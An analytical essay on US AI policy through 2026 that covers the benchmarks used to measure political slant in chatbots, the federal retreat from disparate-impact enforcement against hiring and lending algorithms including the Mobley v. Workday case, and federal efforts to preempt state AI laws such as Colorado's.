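To enforce any of these clauses, an agency needs a way to tell a slanted model from a neutral one. Researchers began with the questionnaires people use to place themselves on the political spectrum. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, David Rozado (2024) gave 11 such tests to 24 conversational models, and most models scored left of center. He also tested base models, which developers have not yet tuned for conversation, and these scored nearer the center. That could mean tuning causes the slant, but the base models' answers were often too incoherent to support that conclusion. Another problem with these tests is that hardly anyone uses a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire.

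Paired prompts are closer to ordinary use, and both Vought and the Energy Department mention them. The tester writes two requests that differ only in their political side, then compares the answers. For example:

- "Write a short speech in favor of requiring photo identification to vote."
- "Write a short speech against requiring photo identification to vote."

Suppose a model answers the first request with 120 words, one argument and a warning that the subject is controversial, and the second with 300 words and three developed arguments. Each speech might look acceptable on its own, but a grader comparing them would see that the model argued one side more fully and would mark the pair as uneven.

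The tester repeats this for many subjects. If 90 pairs out of 100 are even, the model scores 90 percent. That score doesn't show which way the other ten pairs slant. If five favor the left and five the right, the unevenness looks like carelessness. If nine favor the left and one the right, the model has a net leftward slant of eight pairs in 100. An agency looking for partisan bias would need to see the net slant as well as the score.

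Anthropic (2025), in *Measuring political bias in Claude*, applied the method to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts covered nine kinds of task, such as essays, stories and analysis. Another model graded the answers for even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing views, and refusals. The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

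Anthropic designed this test and used its own model as the main grader, which is a reason for caution. But two competitors' models scored higher than Anthropic's, and using GPT-5 as the grader gave broadly similar results. The differences among the top four are too small to matter. Grok scored well despite the complaint about its answers on South Africa and the Holocaust. A model can treat Democrats and Republicans equally well and still repeat falsehoods, so a good score on paired prompts does not show that it satisfies both of Trump's principles.

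OpenAI (2025), in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, varied the slant of the question instead of asking for opposite outputs. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from a strongly liberal wording to a strongly conservative one. A model then graded each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- escalating the user's political language;
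- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side of a question with several;
- refusing to engage without a good reason.

GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and strongly liberal wording biased answers more than strongly conservative wording did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That rate is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about subjects other than politics. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, 0.01 percent of all answers would be one percent of the political ones. The comparison between models is more useful, though OpenAI chose the questions, defined the faults and supplied the grader.

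In the Stanford study *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) used human judgments instead of automated graders. More than 10,000 Americans made about 180,000 judgments of answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left slant, though Republicans saw a larger one. A year after the Gemini episode, respondents saw Google's models as the least slanted. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant and tended to like the answers more.

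This study is the best evidence for Trump's complaint, because it does not depend on a company's definition of bias and even people who might have welcomed the slant noticed it. But it measures perception, and people may perceive an accurate answer as slanted when the facts favor one side. The study also implies that part of the remedy is easy, since an agency can write its own system prompt.

*IssueBench* (2025), by Röttger and colleagues, used more realistic prompts, based on what people ask chatbots to write. It combined about 3,900 templates with 212 political issues to produce 2.49 million prompts. Models from different developers took very similar positions, and where a comparison with American voters was possible, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The similarity between companies' models suggests a shared cause, such as similar training text or tuning methods,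 and makes it less likely that one company's staff built in their own politics.

All of these tests used models that the leading companies have since replaced. An agency buying in late 2026 would have to repeat the tests, and GSA's final clause gives it the right to do so. In its March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its benchmarks secret. Secrecy makes it harder for vendors to train a model to pass the test, but it also makes it hard for anyone to dispute what the government counts as ideological.

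### Whether a model can be neutral

Fisher and colleagues (2025) state the main difficulty in the title of their paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible, But Here Is How to Approximate It*. To answer a political question, a model has to select facts, order them and choose words, and each choice can help one side. "Undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" describe the same person, but both terms have political associations, as do many of the alternatives. Refusing to answer is not neutral either, because silence usually favors whoever benefits from the current arrangement. Hickok makes the related argument that a model gives more weight to the views that appear most often in its training data, whether or not they are correct.

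Vought's two principles can also conflict. For example, one prompt might ask for an article arguing that human activity is warming the planet, and another for an article arguing that it is not. To treat the two prompts identically, a model has to present weak evidence as strong. If its answers reflect the evidence instead, the first article will be more confident, and a paired test will count the difference as slant. Testers can avoid this problem by using only subjects on which informed people disagree about values, such as the proper level of taxation. But someone has to choose those subjects, and deciding whether climate change or gender belongs among them is itself political.

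Fisher and colleagues reply that a model can still approximate neutrality, and propose eight techniques for doing so. For instance, a model can present several reasonable positions or disclose its slant, and a developer can apply the same rules across all political subjects. A market with many differently slanted models may be fairer as a whole than any one of them. Each technique has drawbacks. Presenting several positions, for example, makes answers longer and can make a fringe view seem respectable.

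No model can be perfectly neutral, as the impossibility argument holds, but a sensible purchasing rule doesn't require perfection. Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed enough on Anthropic's test to matter, and the Stanford experiment shows that a simple instruction can reduce the slant people see. The argument is a stronger objection to a rule that makes payment depend on a model *being* neutral, because a vendor can never prove that it has complied and an official can always find a violation.

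Trump seems to have anticipated some of this, since he told the budget office to account for "technical limitations" and give vendors some latitude. GSA's move to "reasonable efforts" goes further. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted GSA's move with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

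### The defense of the order and the objections to it

The government, like any customer, may specify what it buys. An agency that serves people of every political view has a better reason than most to insist on a nonpartisan tool, just as it would expect an employee who answers the public's letters to be nonpartisan. The order does not apply to private sales, allows compliance through disclosure, and tells officials to avoid demanding trade secrets. Some critics accept its basic aim. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, told Will that bias is a significant problem in various models and that the government should evaluate them for it.

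The free-speech objection is that the order will also affect what people outside the government get from AI. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) called the government tech's biggest buyer and predicted that companies would have to weigh content decisions against the administration's wishes. A company that sells one model to everybody may adjust it to please its most powerful customer. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argued that the order would in practice make companies conform to the administration's ideology, promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

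The strength of this objection depends partly on engineering. If developers supply separate government versions with their own instructions, as one expert quoted by Michigan Public thought they might, the public's chatbots could stay the same. If they alter the underlying model to meet the contract, the public gets the altered model too. The law draws a similar distinction. In a 2013 case about foreign aid, the Supreme Court held that the government may set conditions on the work it funds but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that work. Under that rule, a neutrality term that applies only to what an agency receives looks fairly safe, but a threat to drop a company because of what its public chatbot says about the president would not.

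Courts have not yet drawn that line for AI models. The closest recent ruling concerns a different Trump order, which makes contractors disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that a Maryland federal judge refused to block the order, finding that its critics had not shown a likely violation of free speech. That order governs contractors' conduct, so the ruling is a weak guide to rules about what a model may write.

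Vague terms make the problem worse, because a company that cannot tell what the government forbids will avoid more than it has to. GSA's final clause allows the government to test for "unsolicited ideological content". McSherry was not sure exactly what that meant and worried that officials could declare a subject ideological and then refuse to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final clause much less open to abuse than the drafts, but thought that even "reasonable efforts" toward objectivity left officials some room to put political pressure on vendors. The Grok case gives some support to this worry, which is most serious when officials apply a vague rule to some companies and not others.

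Civil-rights groups have a different complaint, that the order could discourage developers from correcting bias. Trump's definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which researchers use to explain how a system can treat people unfairly without anyone intending it. A developer who notices that a model describes every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man might feel safer leaving the stereotype in place, because correcting it could count as manipulating "sexual representation". Whether unequal outcomes alone make a system biased is a separate legal dispute, but even people who think they don't could want to fix this stereotype.

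The groups disagree with the administration over which biases a vendor should have to look for, not over using federal contracts to fight bias. In *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), civil-rights and civil-society organizations commended GSA for consulting the public and said they hoped to "strengthen and expand" its rules. The EFF, EPIC, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology later listed the "unbiased AI principles" among their key concerns about the June draft.

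The Energy Department's clause suggests that the two aims are compatible. The same test can detect whether a model favors one party and whether it treats two people differently. A tester gives the model the same job application twice, changing only the applicant's name, and compares the answers. The department asks for both kinds of testing, though only "where feasible". GSA's final clause doesn't specify what kind of "bias" it means, so the officials who choose the benchmarks determine whether a model bought through GSA has to pass a test for treating people differently.

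## The withdrawal of federal disparate-impact enforcement

Trump's order against "woke AI" concerns the output that federal users get from a model. Civil-rights statutes, mostly passed in the 1960s and 1970s, govern private companies' use of software to reject job applicants, borrowers or tenants. In 2025 the Trump administration removed federal guidance on how those statutes cover AI, then turned against disparate impact, the main doctrine through which they apply to algorithms.

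### How the law reaches a hiring model

An employer commits disparate treatment when it treats someone worse because of a protected trait, for example by rejecting women for being women. Disparate impact does not require that motive. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Although lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Court held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

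Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps, as government lawyers explain in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
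2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Suppose a company screens applicants with a model that passes 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women. Investigators have long used the four-fifths rule to decide whether such a gap deserves attention. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a group's pass rate is a sign of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. In this example, the women's rate is about 67 percent of the men's. The model would have to pass at least 48 percent of women to meet the guideline.

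The ratio measures a gap but doesn't show what caused it or whether it is unlawful. With ten applicants of each sex, six men and four women would pass, and if one more woman passed, the ratio would rise to 0.83. With 1,000 of each, the difference would be 200 people, which chance could hardly explain. Even then, the gap might be lawful if, for example, the job requires an engineering license that 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women hold. A perfectly accurate check for the license would give the same ratio of 0.67.

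A high ratio doesn't rule out disparate impact either. A model that passes 99 percent of men and 90 percent of women has a ratio of 0.91, although it rejects women ten times as often as men. The guidelines therefore also allow investigators to consider statistical significance.

Suppose the model marks down résumés with gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have raised children. The employer has a defense if it can show that the scores predict performance. But suppose another version of the model ignores the gaps, predicts performance just as well, and passes 60 percent of men and 52 percent of women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's rises to 0.87, and an employer that refused to switch could lose the case. Software makes such comparisons unusually practical, because a developer can train several versions and run them on the same applications.

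The developer in this example wanted accurate scores, and the employer wanted to save time. Neither wanted to reject women, so a law that banned only disparate treatment would probably not cover what either of them did.

### The missing guidance and the April order

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, published a document on hiring software and disability in May 2022 and another in May 2023 that advised employers to check their hiring software for adverse impact. The agency removed both from its website after Andrea Lucas became acting chair in January 2025. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, traces the removals to Trump's January orders on AI and reports that the Labor Department also took down guidance. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC kept one page on AI and disability, with a video and dead links.

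Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told TechTarget that the guidance had only helped employers understand how Title VII already applied. Removing it therefore did not change anyone's legal duties, but employers lost a federal explanation of how to test a model.

The larger change came on April 23, 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, he made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He did not mention AI, and his reasons concerned race and the Constitution, so this part of the fairness agenda would probably have been under attack even without hiring algorithms.

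Trump told every agency to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. He ordered the Attorney General and the EEOC chair to review pending cases within 45 days, and gave agencies 90 days to review existing consent judgments (court-enforced settlements). He also withdrew the 1966 and 1973 presidential approvals of parts of the Justice Department's rules for recipients of federal money.

An executive order like this can direct federal lawyers and start the repeal of regulations, but it can't amend a statute, overrule a court, cancel a state law or stop private lawsuits. Trump acknowledged the limit on state law by asking the Attorney General to look for federal laws that might displace state disparate-impact rules. The order may also narrow what OMB's memo from the same month requires of agencies' own AI.

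The EEOC followed with a memorandum to its field offices on September 15, 2025. It planned to close all pending disparate-impact charges by the end of that month and send the people who filed them letters allowing them to sue, according to Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC’s Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*. They could still pursue their claims, but the EEOC would no longer investigate them for free. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency had also eliminated the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labor economists. The effects of these cuts may outlast the policy, because a later administration could restore the guidance in a day but would need much longer to rebuild the staff.

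### Rule changes and their status

Agencies then began to remove the doctrine from their regulations. How much that matters depends on whether anyone else can enforce it.

| Area and law | Federal change | Latest step by December 2026 | Can private people sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Title VII) | EEOC withdrawing the 1978 guidelines | White House review | yes, under the statute |
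| Federally funded programs (Title VI) | agencies deleting "effects" rules | rescinded at four departments, proposed at the housing department | no, since 2001 |
| Credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | "effects test" removed | in force, with two lawsuits pending | disputed |
| Housing (Fair Housing Act) | rule on disparate impact to be deleted | proposed | yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
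| Consumer protection (FTC Act) | FTC has stopped bringing such cases | in effect | no |

The loss of disparate-impact enforcement is most complete under Title VI, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, as many hospitals, schools and police departments do. Agencies, rather than Congress, added the disparate-impact standard, through regulations. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private parties could not sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies.

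The Justice Department deleted its disparate-impact provisions in a final rule on December 10, 2025. The Transportation Department announced the same step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department. If a school district's dropout-prediction software wrongly flags black students more often than white students, and nobody intended it, neither the students' parents nor the Education Department can now pursue a disparate-impact claim under Title VI, though state law may help the parents.

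In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published its rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. This was the first time in nearly 50 years that the government had read the act that way, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already told Congress its examiners were looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Examiners will seldom find such evidence in a credit-scoring model that nobody designed to discriminate.

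The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) sued to overturn the rule, arguing that only "Washington's commitment" had changed, not the statute or the court decisions. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that NFHA did not ask for an emergency order, so the rule stays in force while both sides seek judgment without a trial. In October another civil-rights group filed a second suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The outcome is uncertain because the act, unlike Title VII, does not spell out a disparate-impact test. Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

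The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has moved more slowly. In January 2026 it proposed deleting its disparate-impact rule under the Fair Housing Act and leaving disparate-impact questions to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) also proposed deleting its Title VI provisions and reopened comments for 60 days. It has reason to be careful, because when the first Trump administration narrowed the fair-housing rule in 2020, a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the change before it took effect. Deleting the rule would not end private disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about a Texas housing agency that the act itself permits them.

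The FTC stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases in August 2026. It argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies consider race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Title VII is the hardest of these laws for the administration to change because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, so the administration reinterpreted it. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the commission's guidelines were unconstitutional. In the office's view, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related. Under the same interpretation, a plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well,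 including on cost.

Under that reading, the employer in the earlier example would need only a plausible reason to think its model's scores were useful, and would have little need to show that they predict performance. The case would then depend on whether the version that ignored employment gaps was as good. If that was "reasonably debatable", the woman would lose.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the statute's history. Congress passed the 1991 act partly to restore the concept of business necessity that courts used before *Wards Cove*, a 1989 decision that favored employers. The office relies on *Wards Cove* and later cases, and argues that the 1991 act reversed only that decision's ruling on who must persuade the court. The opinion "does not have the force and effect of law", as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes, but employers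 can use its arguments in court.

The EEOC planned to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the agency had sent the text to the White House for review. After a withdrawal, an expert witness could still calculate a four-fifths ratio, and a judge could consider it.

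### What survives: *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to manage and screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating.

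In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. She accepted that a vendor could be liable as the agent of employers that had delegated their screening to it. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that the law covered Workday. In May 2025, three weeks after Trump's order, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over.

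The case kept growing after federal policy changed. In June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil-rights laws did not apply. The judge called that position "odd" for a California company and suggested that it would expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

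Trump's order could not end this lawsuit, because a private person brought it under statutes that Congress and California had passed. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not cover the age claim. The office excluded age in a footnote because courts do not treat age as they treat race under the Constitution.

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates, more than three years after Mobley sued. An applicant usually can't see how a model scored other people, or even whether a model rejected him. The EEOC can demand an employer's records while it investigates a charge, but a private plaintiff generally has to file a lawsuit and survive a motion to dismiss before he can get them. Private suits are therefore a weak substitute for federal enforcement when each person has lost little and the company holds the evidence.

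States can fill part of the gap. According to NFHA (2026), fourteen state attorneys general promised in September 2026 to keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections in jobs, lending, housing, education and health care. Husch Blackwell reports that since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring and promotion. Colorado passed a broader law, which the administration has opposed.

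### Quotas and intent

The administration's main argument is that employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal results will hire by race to make the results equal. Its best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results to avoid a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had itself discriminated, because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a suit.

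*Ricci* shows that the pressure is real, but also that the law already punished an employer for giving in to it. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the city gave in even though the threat was weak, which suggests that other employers do so without ending up in court. That may be right, but the office cites court decisions and legal scholarship, and neither it nor Trump's order gives figures on how often employers use quotas. Trump also exaggerated when he described a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, since the applicant has to prove what caused the gap and the employer then has a defense. The Supreme Court considered the danger of quotas in its 2015 housing decision and limited the doctrine rather than abolishing it.

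A hiring-software vendor could keep adjusting a model until the ratio reached 0.81, without checking whether the model still selected good workers. But in 1991 Congress banned the crudest method, setting different cutoff scores by race or sex. Removing an input that doesn't predict job performance is different, because it treats every applicant by the same rule and doesn't make the employer's selections less accurate.

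The opinion is unclear about that second kind of correction. The office writes that even race-neutral changes are intentional discrimination if the employer makes them to alter the racial balance. It also accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact can be evidence of discrimination. If an employer learns that one of two equally accurate models has a smaller racial gap, it might face a lawsuit for racial balancing if it chooses that model because of the gap, or for disparate impact if it refuses.

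Civil-rights groups reply that a law confined to intent would miss most discrimination by algorithms. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of such groups, accuses Trump in *Trump’s Executive Order* of misunderstanding the law. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee on the EEOC, criticized the agency's retreat by pointing to the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* adds that AI cases are difficult in practice because they often lack the usual traceable human decision.

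Under an intent-based law, a court must look for a motive in the people who build and use a model, because the model has none. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle EEOC claims that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An intent-based law can handle that case because a person wrote the rule, but it has much more trouble with a model that learns from past hiring data to mark down something associated with race or age. In *Mobley*, for example, the claims about intent failed while the claims about impact went on.

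The Office of Legal Counsel would still let plaintiffs use statistics as evidence of intent, and an employer's refusal to switch to an equally good model could be strong evidence. But this evidence depends on someone having tested the models. HUD objects that organizations may not know about unintended disparities unless they pay to investigate them, and it counts the investigation as a cost of the doctrine. Civil-rights groups consider prompting such investigations a large part of the doctrine's purpose. An employer that never compares its pass rates will not discover a better model, so plaintiffs will have no refusal to cite as evidence of intent.

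Neither side has good measurements of how often disparate-impact law produces quotas or how many biased systems it prevents, and both may become harder to measure. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual reports in which employers summarize their workers' race and sex (EEOC 2026). Kotagal defended the data as useful for disparate-impact analysis but lost the vote 2–1, according to Seyfarth. The reports count employees, not rejected applicants, so they could rarely prove a case against a screening model, but they can help identify employers whose hiring deserves a closer look.

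## Federal action against state AI laws

The federal retreat left states free to write their own AI rules, and several did. Colorado had passed the broadest AI bias law in 2024, covering AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or health care. California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Republicans in Congress and then the president tried to stop such laws through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

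### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt was a clause in Trump's 2025 budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act". The version that the House passed in May would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It had a few exceptions, including one for laws that made AI easier to deploy. The wording covered both AI safety and AI bias laws, since SB 53 regulates AI models and Colorado's law regulated automated decisions. House Republicans did not propose a federal rule to replace either kind of law.

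The Senate was using reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority but is limited to budget matters. Its Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal money. Under the text it released on June 5, states would have had to pause their AI laws for ten years to share in $500 million of new broadband funds, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. An even split would have given each state $10 million, which California could easily have done without. Critics feared the text also put older, much larger broadband grants at risk.

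Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the pause would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. Inside Privacy reports that she and Cruz agreed on a shorter pause of five years, with exemptions for some state laws. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Blackburn then backed out, citing "problems with the language", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. She and three other senators, the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins, proposed deleting the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

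A broad coalition supported that vote. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had written to Congress against the moratorium, and PBS reports that parents whose children had died from online harms also asked lawmakers to remove it. WPLN lists state and local lawmakers and AI safety advocates among the opponents. According to The Markup (2025), Democrats were united, and the few Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Those Republican concerns did not include discrimination by algorithms.

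The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates the Senate's support for state regulation. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed, and he maintained that the compromise "could have passed easily" if she had stayed with it. Nobody can verify that, but more than one senator clearly supported a five-year pause with protections for children.

### The December 2025 order

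On December 11, 2025, Trump tried again without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He had three complaints about state AI laws: that 50 different sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups; that states increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias within models"; and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He also made the common mistake of crediting Executive Order 14179 with revoking Biden's order.

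Trump gave these instructions:

| Who | Instruction | Deadline | What could displace a state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | a court ruling |
| Commerce Secretary | List "onerous" state laws, including any that make models alter "truthful outputs" or compel unconstitutional disclosures | March 11, 2026 | nothing in the list itself, which guides other officials |
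| Commerce Department's broadband office | Deny listed states the broadband money left over after network construction | March 11, 2026 | a state's choice to give up its law |
| All agencies | Consider refusing discretionary grants to states that pass or enforce such laws | none | a state's choice to give up its law |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | a regulation within the FCC's legal powers |
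| FTC | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require altered outputs | March 11, 2026 | a court's agreement that the two laws conflict |
| White House advisers | Draft a preemption law | none | an act of Congress |

The AI Action Plan had only recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. The new order also put states' broadband funding at risk, and it let agencies ask a state to sign a binding promise not to enforce one of its AI laws.

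Trump's order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, and a state's own purchase and use of AI, but only from the draft law that White House advisers are to write. The child-safety exemption met one of Blackburn's objections to the moratorium. The task force could still sue over a child-safety law, though, and an agency could still count such a law against a state that applied for a grant. The order has no exemption for state laws on discrimination or frontier safety.

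Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force a day early, in a January 9 memo to all Justice Department employees (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The Commerce Department was late with its list and still had not published it in May, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026). The FCC's deadline depends on that publication. On March 20 the White House released a legislative framework recommending that Congress limit the rules states can impose on AI developers, according to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado*.

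### Could Colorado's law force false results?

Colorado's law was the only example Trump gave of a bad state law. He wrote that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might push models into giving "false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. He cited this as an example of ideological bias, a term he had used in the order on "woke AI" for slanted chatbot answers. Colorado's law, however, addressed unequal treatment of people in areas such as mortgages, college admissions and hiring.

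Suppose a Colorado bank uses a model to predict which mortgage applicants will default. Two neighborhoods each have 1,000 applicants with the same income, debts and payment history, but 60 would default in the first and 90 in the second, where most residents are black. A model that uses addresses would accurately put the risk at 6 percent in the first neighborhood and 9 percent in the second. If the bank rejects everyone with a risk above 8 percent, it lends to all the applicants from the first neighborhood and none from the second, although 910 of those it rejects would have repaid.

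If the bank drops addresses from the model, everyone gets a score of 7.5 percent. That score is less informative but still true, because 150 of the 2,000 would default. The bank then approves everyone and gains 910 good customers and 90 bad ones. Alternatively, it could keep the original scores and lend to the second group with mortgage insurance. Changing a lending decision does not falsify anything, because a decision is neither true nor false.

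To get a false result, the bank would have to do something like subtract three points from the score of every black applicant in the second neighborhood, giving a score of 6 percent to people who default at a rate of 9 percent. But that is differential treatment by race, which federal lending law already forbids and Colorado's definition also covered.

Colorado's law required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, which it defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". It did not require equal approval rates. Trump's quotation of the definition leaves out the word "unlawful". Disparate-impact doctrine allows a defense of business need, so the bank might have been able to keep using addresses.

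Trump's claim is more plausible as a prediction about how cautious companies would behave. A bank unsure how much care counted as reasonable might have skewed its scores to avoid being sued, much as some employers might hire by quota. That would be a reason to write clearer rules on what a company has to do, but it does not support Trump's suggestion that the law itself required falsehoods.

### The lawsuit and the repeal

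Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, to block the state's AI bias law before it took effect on June 30. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on xAI's side. This was the administration's first attempt in court to limit states' power over AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

Brett Shumate, the head of the department's Civil Division, repeated the charge about "false results", but the department's legal claim was that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department argued that the state compelled companies to discriminate by making them prevent unintended disparities by race and sex. It said the state also violated the guarantee by exempting some uses of AI meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

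This argument is a version of the administration's worry about quotas. It is stronger than the argument about falsehood because it applies even if every score is accurate. Colorado's exemption also protected efforts to correct past discrimination, while other uses had to meet the general standard. But the exemption was narrower than the department's phrase "discriminatory algorithms" suggests, since it covered using AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers. A bank could have relied on it to advertise in a neighborhood it had neglected, but it is not clear that the exemption would have let the bank approve applicants there by race.

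No court decided the question before the law changed. The state, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause because legislators might amend the law. In late April a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the old law with a narrower one from January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

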